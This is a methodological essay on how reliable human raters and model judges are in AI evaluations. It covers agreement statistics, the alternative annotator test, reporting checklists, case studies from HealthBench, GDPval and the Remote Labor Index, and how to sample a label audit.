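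A team can check for this without any adjudication. If one system still scores higher than another when all its own conflicts count as failures and all the other's count as passes, no way of settling the conflicts can reverse their order. The two models in the running example meet this condition, since the stronger one scores at least 85% and the weaker one at most 55%. For systems that don't meet it, such as X and Y, the investigators should choose the scheme before they see any labels and publish both extremes. The extremes don't allow for mistakes on which the raters agreed, so a ranking that passes the check can still be wrong.

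The way disagreements are resolved can change absolute rates and counts of rare failures even when it does not change rankings. If both raters flag 2 of 1,000 outputs as dangerous and only one flags each of another 8, the failure rate is between 0.2% and 1.0%. Observed agreement is 99.2%, but a developer that had promised to keep dangerous outputs below 0.5% could pass or fail depending on who settles the 8 disagreements.

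## Comparisons of model judges with human raters

Two people need weeks to label thousands of outputs, so many evaluations use a model judge for some or all of the work. The judge can label every output while people check a random sample, or it can replace one or both human raters. The less people label, the more an evaluation depends on the judge's mistakes being rare and evenly spread across the systems being compared.

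### Three roles for a judge

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* used GPT-4.1 to label whether each model's text mentioned a misleading hint planted in the medical question. A person labelled 100 randomly chosen texts blind and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 97 of them, with a kappa of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.00) and an AC1 of 0.94. Spotting a mention is easier than deciding whether a medical answer is right, so this result cannot be extended to judging correctness.

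Some hints were false clinical claims, and others stated that a certain option was correct. All three disagreements involved false claims, and each time GPT-4.1 marked a mention where the person marked none. If the person was right, GPT-4.1 misjudged 3 of the 14 texts with no mention of a false claim (21%) and none of the 24 texts with no mention of the other type of hint.

This differential error exaggerates the study's finding that models comment less often on bare statements than on false claims. GPT-5.4 did not comment on about 52% of the false claims and 87% of the bare statements. Correcting the first figure for a 21% error rate raises it to about 66%, still below 87%. But that error rate is based on 14 texts and could be anywhere from 5% to 51%, and a rate of 40% would remove the difference. The widest gap for any model was 10% against 73%, and no plausible error rate would remove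 it.

A judge can also serve as the second rater, as GPT-4o did alongside Ribeiro and Zutshi's human coder. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature surveys, replaced one person on a panel of experts with a judge. Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 with the judge and 0.66 with experts only. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replace each person in turn with the model, recalculate Krippendorff's alpha on resampled items, and test statistically whether it stays within a set margin of the all-human value. The model passed on film ratings (*p* = 0.004) but not on political fact-checking (*p* = 0.155).

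If adding a model judge to a group of human raters barely changes alpha, that is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. A judge that labels at random will also hardly change alpha if the raters barely agree with each other. And if the raters agree because they all miss the same mistakes, a judge will agree with them most by missing those mistakes too.

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tested a jury of three language models that could replace human raters. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 3,334 diagnoses, most of them written by language models, for 300 patient cases from South African hospitals. The jury compared each diagnosis with one that a panel of two specialists had already agreed on for that case. The jury therefore still needed doctors to write the reference diagnoses, and replaced only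 the raters who compare answers with them.

The panels also scored 330 of the diagnoses. On scales from 1 to 5, the jury's average scores were 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the panels'. Weighted kappa was only 0.44 for the main diagnosis and 0.22 for the list of alternatives. The jury nevertheless ranked the eight systems much as the panels did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78. A jury this strict could be useful for ranking systems, but its raw scores would badly understate the systems' quality.

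*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used no human labels. Six LLM judges assessed GPT-4o-mini's responses to 356 prompts on six yes-or-no criteria. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the judges for the English responses, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions in areas such as finance | Violence and other overt harm |
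|---|---|---|
| The response is safe | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| The model refused | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| The response is helpful | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| The response is culturally sensitive | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed well on refusals of violent requests, which are easy to recognise, but not on whether financial advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, gave them all the same label. One judge failing many responses while five pass them all is enough to bring alpha below zero. The disagreement seems to come from a gap in the rule, which did not define "safe" clearly enough to settle whether a model may give financial advice. A team that used only one of these judges would have reported a very different safety rate depending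 on which one it chose, and would have seen no disagreement that could reveal the problem.

### Judges that contradict themselves

A model can give different verdicts on the same output because it normally generates text partly at random. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with an article, alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Qwen 3, which had the highest alpha on both tasks, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

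Newer judges may score more consistently, but consistency varies between them. When Rouillard and colleagues had o3 and two other models score three diagnoses 30 times each, the standard deviation of the safety score averaged 0.10 points for o3 and more than 0.4 for the other two.

Investigators can make a model judge repeat its verdicts exactly by turning off the random choice of words. In the summary task, Qwen 3 then agreed perfectly with itself but repeated the same mistakes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, was 79.2%, compared with an average of 79.4% for single runs with the randomness on.

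Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy slightly, from 79.4% to 80.6%. If the runs had made independent errors, at the same rate for both kinds of summary, the majority would have been right about 89% of the time. Repeating the run therefore gave about an eighth of the gain that two more independent raters would have brought.

Running a model judge several times cancels only its random errors. A model that misreads a rule will usually misread it in every run, so investigators should not report agreement between runs as agreement between two raters.

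### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies should help more, but not as much as using the same number of independent judges. The errors of Hossain and colleagues' three leading judges had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Rouillard and colleagues found a similar overlap among mistakes that could harm patients. They counted a severe error when a panel rated a diagnosis as dangerous and a judge scored its safety at least three points higher than the panel did. The rates were 5.3% for Opus, 7.4% for Gemini and 3.2% for o3, or 5, 7 and 3 errors in about 95 dangerous diagnoses. If the errors were independent, two or more judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one diagnosis, but they did so on five of the eight where at least one judge failed. The jury's average score was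 wrong on four of those eight, so it did no better than o3 alone.

Not all eight were the judges' mistakes. In one case, the panel had overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis in the answer. In another, the panel knew the patient's age, which changed the right treatment, but the judges had not been given it. When judges all lack the same information, they can all fail together, however different the models are.

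A jury of three models also did no better than its best member in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.56 for Kimi, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.75 for Gemini and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. Possible reasons are that the judges share errors and that the two weaker ones can outvote the best. A team with enough human labels to compare its judges may do as well with the best one alone, at a third of the cost.

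Low agreement between model judges does not prove that their errors are independent, because models can share factual mistakes and still disagree about a vague criterion, as the six safety judges did.

### The ceiling claim

Many papers compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and some treat the human figure as the highest a judge could reach. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of questions on Indian artefacts. Its evaluator is a program that extracts each answer and compares it with a key, but people make the same argument about model judges. For a tenth of the responses, two of the paper's authors marked whether the program had scored each one correctly, so they were not blind to its verdicts. Kappa between the two authors was 0.92, which the paper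 calls an upper bound, and their kappas with the program were 0.85 and 0.84.

A model judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, so agreement between people is not an upper limit for the judge. If two people each err independently on 10% of outputs, and half of the outputs are correct, their kappa with each other is 0.64. A perfect judge agrees with each of them on 90% of the outputs, for a kappa of 0.80. The judge's kappa is higher because both people's mistakes lower their agreement with each other, while only one person's mistakes affect each comparison with the judge.

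When half of the outputs are correct and errors are independent, kappa between two raters is approximately the product of their Youden's indices (*J*). A judge then agrees with people more than they agree with each other whenever its *J* is higher than theirs. The three kappas for the Indian artefacts imply a *J* of about 0.88 for the program and 0.95 to 0.96 for the people. The program agreed with the people less than they agreed with each other because it made more mistakes. A perfect evaluator would have scored about 0.96 with one person and 0.95 with the other, above the "upper bound" of 0.92. These figures are rough because people who could see the program's verdicts may have copied some of its errors.

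Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, also found, in a large set of simulations, that a model can agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other. This can happen, for example, when a model trained on many people's labels learns what they have in common and averages out their individual errors.

Agreement between model judges and human raters has often come close to agreement among the humans themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) both compared their judges with several human raters. The table adds their kappas to those above.

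| Study | Between people | Between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Ranjan and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.84 and 0.85 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *DeepSurvey* | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (memorisation) | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Rouillard and colleagues (clinical reasoning, weighted) | 0.31 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the jury agreed with the original panels better than a second set of human panels did. The second panels rescored only 30 diagnoses, so their kappa could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.59. On those 30, the jury had the higher kappa for reasoning in 87% of bootstrap samples but did slightly worse on the main diagnosis. This is modest evidence that, on a real task, a model judge can agree with human raters better than other humans do.

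The gap of 0.05 in *EUDAIMONIA* is also uncertain. It is based on 90 comparisons between people and 180 between a person and the judge, so its standard error is about 0.09. The judge might be as consistent as a person or considerably worse.

A model judge can be more accurate than human raters even when the raters agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967, and the paper argues that large gaps between their scores and the judges' are therefore unlikely to come from noise in the human scores. This holds for random noise, but a judge also disagrees with the raters when it notices a mistake they all missed. For example, in Cecil and Freedman's study, nearly all the errors GPT-5 reported looked like false positives until adjudicators checked them.

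*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives conditions under which a model's accuracy against combined human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. This bound cannot hold if the model and the human raters make many of the same mistakes.

### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas leaves open how close they need to be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model judge is close enough to human raters. It needs at least three people who have all labelled the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs.

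The investigators set aside one person, *h*, and treat the others' labels as the standard. For each output, they calculate what share of the others gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as *h*. The judge scores a point if its share is at least as large as *h*'s, and *h* scores a point if the reverse is true, so both score when they tie. The judge's average over all outputs is ρ_judge and the person's is ρ_h. The null hypothesis is

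ρ_judge ≤ ρ_h − ε

and the alternative is that ρ_judge is larger than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the extra cost of human labels, so a judge can win even if it is slightly worse than the person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.15 for skilled annotators.

A paired *t*-test then compares the average difference *d* = ρ_h − ρ_judge with ε:

*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the difference across outputs and *n* is the number of outputs. The investigators repeat the test for each person and adjust the *p*-values for multiple testing. If the judge wins against at least half of the people, they may use it in place of human annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

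When most outputs are correct, the allowance can let a judge pass the test without detecting any errors. Suppose that 8 of 100 outputs are wrong and three people label all 100 correctly. A judge that marks every output as correct ties with each person on 92 outputs and loses on 8, so *d* is 0.08 and *s* is 0.273. With ε at 0.15, *t* is −2.57 and *p* is 0.006, so the judge wins against all three people and passes the test.

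Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels. Evaluations of strong models should use it or test the wrong outputs separately. Some studies already report results by type of item. For example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports separate tests on 74 questions with true presuppositions and 72 with false ones, using three graduate students and an ε of 0.15.

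With three people, each comparison uses only two people's labels as the standard, and the test doesn't check any labels against the written rule. If all three people make the same mistake and the judge gets the item right, the judge scores lower than each of them on that item. Passing therefore means that the judge is a reasonable substitute for another person from the same group, even if that group makes mistakes. The usual two-rater design has too few raters for the test.

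### Combining many model labels with few human ones

A team that can't afford to have people label every output can use a small human-labelled sample to correct a model judge's scores. For pass-or-fail labels, it can use the Rogan–Gladen correction or prediction-powered inference. Rouillard and colleagues used scores from 1 to 5 and corrected them with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that best converts the judges' scores into the human panels' scores. They fitted the curve to the 330 diagnoses with human scores and applied it to about 3,000 others.

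In cross-validation, the curve removed the jury's average strictness and cut its typical error on the main diagnosis from 1.4 points to 1.0. Such a curve shifts scores without reversing their order, so it cannot correct a judge that scores the wrong diagnosis higher. The jury's rank correlation with the panels was 0.68 before the adjustment and 0.67 after it.

Four of the ten language models in the final comparison had produced none of the 330 diagnoses. The correction assumes that the jury is as strict with these newer models as with the older ones. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) gives a reason to check this. In that study, humans labelled 50 items from situation reports written by aid professionals and 50 from machine-written reports. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.76 with the human labels on the professional reports but only 0.47 on the machine-written ones,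 so a sample from professional reports alone would have made it look reliable.

A judge's agreement with human raters can depend on the type of item as well as its source. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. But it cites a test of medical concepts in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. The human-rated sample should therefore include enough outputs from every system and of every important type to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

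*AuthTrace* (2026) checked whether disagreements between its judge and a human annotator favoured any system, and found no pattern. The two agreed on whether an answer was correct about 82% of the time, which implies roughly 36 disagreements in the main sample of 200. With so few disagreements per system, the check could have detected only a large bias.

Investigators should randomly choose which outputs people check, or record each output's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Suppose a model judge fails 50 of 1,000 outputs. People check all 50 and find 40 really wrong, then check a random 100 of the 950 passes and find 3 wrong. Among the checked outputs, the judge caught 40 of the 43 wrong ones, or 93%. But each checked pass stands for 9.5 passes, so about 28 wrong outputs passed in total, and the judge caught about 58%. Finding 3 wrong in 100 is also compatible with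 a true error rate among the passes of anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the judge could have caught between 33% and 87% of the wrong outputs.

Agreement statistics from a selected sample apply only to that sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) picked 300 responses for human rating so that low, middle and high judge scores were all well represented, and warns that its agreement figures should not be extended beyond that subset.

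A random sample avoids the weighting but contains few wrong outputs. If a judge passes 20% of wrong outputs, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 wrong outputs. When 90% of outputs are correct, people would have to label more than 600 to find that many. Labelling more of the outputs on which several judges disagree can reduce the work, provided the team also samples outputs on which the judges agree.

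Human raters need to label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. They also need to use the same written rule as the judge, because Beesetty's experiment showed that the effect of different instructions can be mistaken for a difference between people and models. The sample also needs more than one rater. In both *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context* and *AuthTrace*, one person's labels served as the standard, so that person's mistakes counted as errors by the judge.

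## What published evaluations report, and cases where raters agreed and were wrong

When people's labels are the standard of correctness, readers need to know who produced them and how, but published studies often leave this out. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, summarise two reviews of studies that tested chatbots on medical questions. The first, of 137 studies found by October 2023, reported that the studies described the blinding of evaluators, the standard for a correct answer and the judging procedure poorly or not at all. The second, of 168 studies found by October 2024, rated only 40 (23.8%) at low risk of bias. That figure is rough because the reviewers used a scale that was designed for non-randomised medical research and fits chatbot studies badly.

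### What the checklists ask for

The team behind the first review then wrote a reporting guideline called CHART (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*). They had 531 people rate draft items in two rounds, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final list of 12 items and 39 subitems. Under CHART, authors should define the standard for a successful answer, describe how they judged the answers, give the number and characteristics of the evaluators, and state whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing.

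CHART is a disclosure checklist, so a weak study can comply with it. In one completed form, *CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a team with four evaluators and 450 chatbot responses entered "N/A" for the standard of correctness because the study had none. The entry is honest and useful to readers, but it doesn't make the scores easier to interpret.

Ye and colleagues' own tool, AQAT:RoB, is used to judge how far a study's methods could have biased its results. Users rate nine possible sources of bias as low, high or unclear risk. Two of them concern evaluators. One is whether the evaluators are suited to judge the quality in question, since a doctor may misjudge how empathetic an answer seems to a patient, and a patient can't judge its medical accuracy. The other is blinding, where users consider both what the investigators did to hide the source of the answers and whether it worked,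 which can be tested, for example, by asking evaluators which answers they thought came from an AI. CHART has no item on whether blinding worked.

Neither tool has a separate item on how often raters agreed, how they settled conflicts, or whether anyone checked the final labels against the written rule. If two well-chosen, well-blinded experts misread the rule in the same way, the study would still get a low-risk rating on both items about evaluators.

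Ye and colleagues tested AQAT:RoB by having pairs of doctors apply it to 16 studies. The doctors agreed on 82.8% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.63. After the team dropped two domains in response to peer review, agreement was 86.1% and kappa was 0.70. The pairs agreed for only 11 of the 16 studies (kappa 0.30) when rating how investigators chose which chatbot answers to assess. The team acknowledges that this test measured reliability, and that others still need to establish whether the tool identifies biased studies.

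### Who judges, and by what standard

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses detailed criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a single model judge, GPT-4.1, applied them. Physicians also labelled a large set of responses so that OpenAI could check the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses those labels.

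In *GDPval*, also from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's and said which they preferred. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, floor plans and games. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The team had tried writing detailed rules for each project, but found that work could satisfy every rule and still fall below professional standards. In a separate comparison, evaluators chose between the work of two agents.

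The table adds the bilingual health study by Wu and colleagues and *Wrong with Confidence* by Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026). Both followed the usual two-rater design more closely. *Wrong with Confidence* tested how models answer questions with essential information missing.

| Evaluation | Basis of judgement | Judges per output | How the result is reached | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
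| HealthBench | Rule: does the response meet the criterion? | One model; usually two physicians in the check | The model's label | Physicians unanimous on 77.5% of cases |
| GDPval | Preference: model's work or professional's? | Three experts | Share of comparisons won | 70.8%, with half credit if only one called a tie |
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | Broad rule: would a client accept it? | Three evaluators | Majority vote | 94.4% |
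| Remote Labor Index, agent against agent | Preference | Two, and a third if needed | Majority vote; a three-way split is a tie | 56.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | Rule: is the answer correct? | Two clinical experts | Discussion to consensus | Kappa above 0.80 |
| Sadi and colleagues | Rule: correct, incorrect or abstained? | One author; two for a sample | One rater's label | Kappa 0.853 |

The agreement figures in the last column can't be compared directly. They measure different things, and the outputs differ in how often they pass.

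### What the judges could tell about the source

OpenAI removed model names from the filenames of the work GDPval's graders saw. It left style and content unchanged, which avoids the risk of altering an output while disguising it. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that graders may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

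Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index knew which work came from an AI. They were trained on common AI failures, such as unreadable text in images or a house that changes shape between views, and were told to stop and fail a project once they found a critical flaw. This probably helped them notice real faults. It could also have made them more likely to reject AI work than a client who didn't know its origin, although they were told to overlook any minor flaw that the freelancer's work shared.

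Language models now often make the comparisons in GDPval. *WorkFactory* (2026), a study of training agents for office work, includes the judge's prompt for a version called GDPval-AA. According to the prompt, the systems' identities are hidden and the judge must not infer them from style. This instruction can't prevent the judge from recognising a system, so the investigators would still need to test whether the judge favours any system.

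### What the agreement figures are worth

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, where a case is one response and one criterion. Of the labels, 77% were "met". Because nearly all cases had two raters, these figures give a Scott's pi of roughly 0.36 and specific agreement of roughly 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met". When one physician found that a response failed a criterion, a second physician therefore agreed only about half the time. If each criterion has one right answer for each response, physicians mislabelled at least 11% of cases on average.

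Choosing different physicians would not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in labels to how strict each physician was, and 15.8% to the criterion. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as inconsistency in how physicians judged particular cases. But their model has no term for the response, so the remainder also includes differences in quality between responses. The disagreement rate implies that about 60% of the variation comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and another 22% from differences between responses that they agreed about.

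Part of that conflict might be avoidable. A separate group of physicians had marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved unsettled medical questions. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while unsettled questions had no effect (a factor of 1.01). Writing fuller conversations would help somewhat, though missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

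For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is then

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

averaged over pairs. They say that kappa and alpha are less applicable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and the ordinal form of alpha exist for exactly this kind of score. Under this formula, graders who judge at random with the same mix of labels agree at least 50% of the time. An average of 70.8% therefore corresponds to a chance-corrected value of at most (0.708 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.42.

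Graders agreed most about the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. That may be true, but agreement would also rise if graders chose at random, picking each model as often as it wins. With no ties, two such graders would agree 52% of the time about a model that wins 39% of comparisons, and 78% of the time about one that wins 12.5%.

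The Remote Labor Index has the highest agreement in the table, 94.4%, but at the time this was weak evidence of reliable judgement because evaluators rejected almost every project. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects and the worst 0.8%. Individual evaluators probably accepted somewhat more, since the published rates reflect majority votes and corrections. Agreement of 94.4% gives a pi of 0.41 if they accepted 5% of the work, but 0.04, barely better than chance, if they accepted 3%. Mazeika and colleagues also revised their instructions until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects, but evaluators could have reached 100% by rejecting every project without opening it.

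The same 94.4% agreement would be much better evidence today. Anthropic reports an automation rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). If evaluators accepted that share of the work, 94.4% agreement would give a pi of 0.88. However, Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' mistakes became harder to find in the 20 minutes each evaluator had.

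OpenAI's other two tests have also changed since these studies. Vellum, a software company, lists scores on a newer test, HealthBench Professional, of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. A slight difference in a grader's error rates between the two models could account for that 2.5-point gap. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, but other researchers still use the tasks. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small model judges agreed with each other in 72% to 77% of comparisons. One of them agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, a sample so small that its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

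### Two raters who made the same mistake

Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two forms. One was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The other left out the subject, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody can reliably answer the second form, so the sensible response is to ask which chief the user means. Besides "correct" and "incorrect", the written rule had the label "abstained" for replies that declined to answer or only asked for clarification.

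Two of the authors scored the replies. Their sheets hid the model's name and the form of the question, although the wording still showed whether the subject was missing. Both authors scored the same 120 of the 1,420 factual replies and agreed on 111 (92.5%). Kappa was 0.853, above even Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800.

Before the analysis, the team compared the labels with the rule and found that both raters had been marking requests for clarification as "incorrect", including all 19 in the 120 shared replies. The raters disagreed on 9 of the shared replies and were both wrong on at least 19. Counting half the disagreements plus the shared errors, their average error rate on these replies was at least 19.6%.

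The team then searched all the factual replies for language of clarification or refusal, reviewed the 468 replies it found, and changed 247 labels to "abstained". Of these, 238 were replies to questions with the subject missing. The final data contain 251 abstentions: the 247 changed labels and four replies that ran out of space before producing any text. Before these changes, the raters had therefore not labelled any reply containing text as "abstained". Counting how often they had used each label would have quickly exposed the problem.

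In the corrected data, models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Under the original labels, the error rate for incomplete questions would have been as high as 68%, and removing the subject would have seemed about twice as harmful. One of the study's main findings, that models ask for clarification about a third of the time, would not have appeared. An earlier version of the paper reported figures based on the uncorrected labels.

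The team could not have detected the raters' shared error from kappa. If both raters had correctly labelled the 19 requests as abstentions, they would still have agreed on 111 of the 120 replies.

In another column of the scoring sheet, the raters recorded whether each reply sounded hedged, qualified or assertive. Their first kappa was only 0.498. They reread the definitions and scored the column again, which the protocol permitted once. Kappa was then 1.0 on 359 replies.

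Perfect agreement is possible if the definitions only require raters to look for words such as "might" and "definitely". But the raters relabelled the same replies knowing that they had disagreed, so the first figure better indicates how clear the definitions were on a first reading. The paper's finding that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge depends on this column.

Sadi and colleagues registered their plan before scoring, and they list nine departures from it. The plan said that both raters would score every output, but each scored about half, and both scored only 600 of the 5,620. They kept no record of adjudication, so the analysis uses one rater's labels wherever the two overlap. Using the other rater's labels barely changes the error rates (to 38.7% and 50.7%), so the disagreements had little effect on the results, but this comparison can't detect mistakes that both raters made.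 The team also collected the outputs a second time after finding faults in the first set of prompts, replaced the statistical tests in its original scripts with the registered ones, excluded four failed requests, measured the length of some answers instead of their completeness, and skipped two planned tests. The other two departures are the changed labels and the rescored column.

Readers can examine all this because the team published every changed label beside the original. Many studies with a kappa of 0.85 publish neither their labels nor a check of them, so nobody can tell how many contain the same kind of mistake.

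The team also checked for only one kind of mistake. They searched for replies whose wording suggested it, with an AI system helping to flag them, and left about 950 factual replies unreviewed. Checking a random sample of those would have shown whether the raters had made other mistakes.

### Correct labels for faulty questions

Raters can also apply a rule exactly and still produce a misleading score. Fourteen of the 142 questions that Sadi and colleagues used came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and included phrases such as "Which of the following". The prompts omitted the answer options, so even the complete versions of these questions were unanswerable. When models tried to answer the complete versions, 91.8% of their answers were marked wrong against an answer key that was probably right. Without the 14 questions, the error rate for complete questions falls from 39.1% to 34.1%.

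In the study by Wu and colleagues, the rule conflicted with one version of the prompt, which told the models to answer yes or no but added that they could say if they did not know. The rule counted "I do not know" as incorrect. With this prompt, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.5% in English and from 93.8% to 91.8% in Chinese, or 96 more failures in 3,300 answers. Some of those failures may be models admitting ignorance, as the prompt allowed. Kappa was above 0.80 in every condition, which is impressive when so few answers are wrong, but it does not show whether an honest "I do not know" should count as a mistake.

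Someone has to read the questions, prompts and rule together, preferably before any scoring, because checking the labels alone would not reveal problems like these.

### Two rechecks of human judgements

Mazeika and colleagues rechecked evaluators' acceptances and rejections in the Remote Labor Index. They reviewed every accepted project, which was feasible because there were so few. They could not review all the rejections, so two authors examined one piece of AI work from each of 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no wrongly rejected work and reported a false-negative rate of at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

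The 5.8% figure is calculated correctly, but "false-negative rate" is a misleading name for it. That term normally means the share of acceptable work that evaluators reject. Nearly all the work in this sample had been rejected, so 5.8% is an upper limit on the share of rejections that were mistaken. If an agent had a published automation rate of 2.5% and 5.8% of the rejections of its work were mistaken, its true rate would be about 8%, and evaluators would have missed about 70% of its acceptable work. Nothing suggests that evaluators did so badly, but finding no mistakes in a sample of 50 can't rule it out.

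Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to review GPT-5 work that a first grader had judged worse than a professional's in GDPval. The new experts rated how serious each failure was, but in about 23% of ratings they chose the option that the first grader was mistaken and the model's work was better. They considered about 29% of the work bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest usable but weaker than the professional's.

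A reversal rate of 23% means that a single expert's verdict in GDPval is weak evidence about any one task. Some of the second group may have deferred to the first verdict, because they knew that another expert had already judged the work to be worse. The rate doesn't show that GPT-5's score was too low, because nobody rechecked its wins, and some of those would presumably have been reversed too. It also doesn't prove that the first graders made mistakes, since two experts can reasonably prefer different work.

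### How to sample and run a label audit

A label audit begins by counting how often the raters used each label for each system. This takes minutes and needs no new judgements. If the rule has a label that nobody used, or one system has far more refusals than the rest, the auditor knows where to look first.

The auditor then needs a random sample, because a search for suspicious wording finds only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. Suppose two raters have labelled 2,000 outputs, a third person has settled their disagreements, and the team can afford to recheck 300. A simple random sample would work, but it is more efficient to divide the outputs into groups and sample each separately. To estimate the total number of wrong labels as precisely as possible, the number of rechecks in each group should be proportional to

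*N*√(*e*(1 − *e*))

where *N* is the size of the group and *e* is the share of its labels that the team expects to be wrong. This is a standard result in survey sampling, and rough guesses for *e* are good enough.

| Group | Outputs | Expected share wrong | Expected wrong labels | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters passed | 1,700 | 4% | 68 | 230 |
| Both raters failed | 100 | 5% | 5 | 15 |
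| Disputed, then settled | 200 | 20% | 40 | 55 |

More than three-quarters of the rechecks go to outputs that both raters passed. Labels in this group are the least likely to be wrong, but the group is so large that it contains most of the wrong labels. If the team rechecked only the 200 disputed outputs, it would find 40 wrong labels and miss the other 73.

To estimate the total number of wrong labels, the auditor multiplies each group's size by the share of wrong labels in its sample, then adds the results. In this example the expected total is 113, with a 95% interval of about 68 to 158, or 3% to 8% of all labels. That is precise enough to distinguish a sound set of labels from a poor one, but not to adjust a score by a fraction of a point.

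Even if the 230 rechecked passes contain no mistakes, the true share of mistakes among all 1,700 passes could still be about 1.3%, or 22 outputs. If the final labels also include 200 correctly labelled failures, the procedure could have missed about a tenth of the outputs that should have failed.

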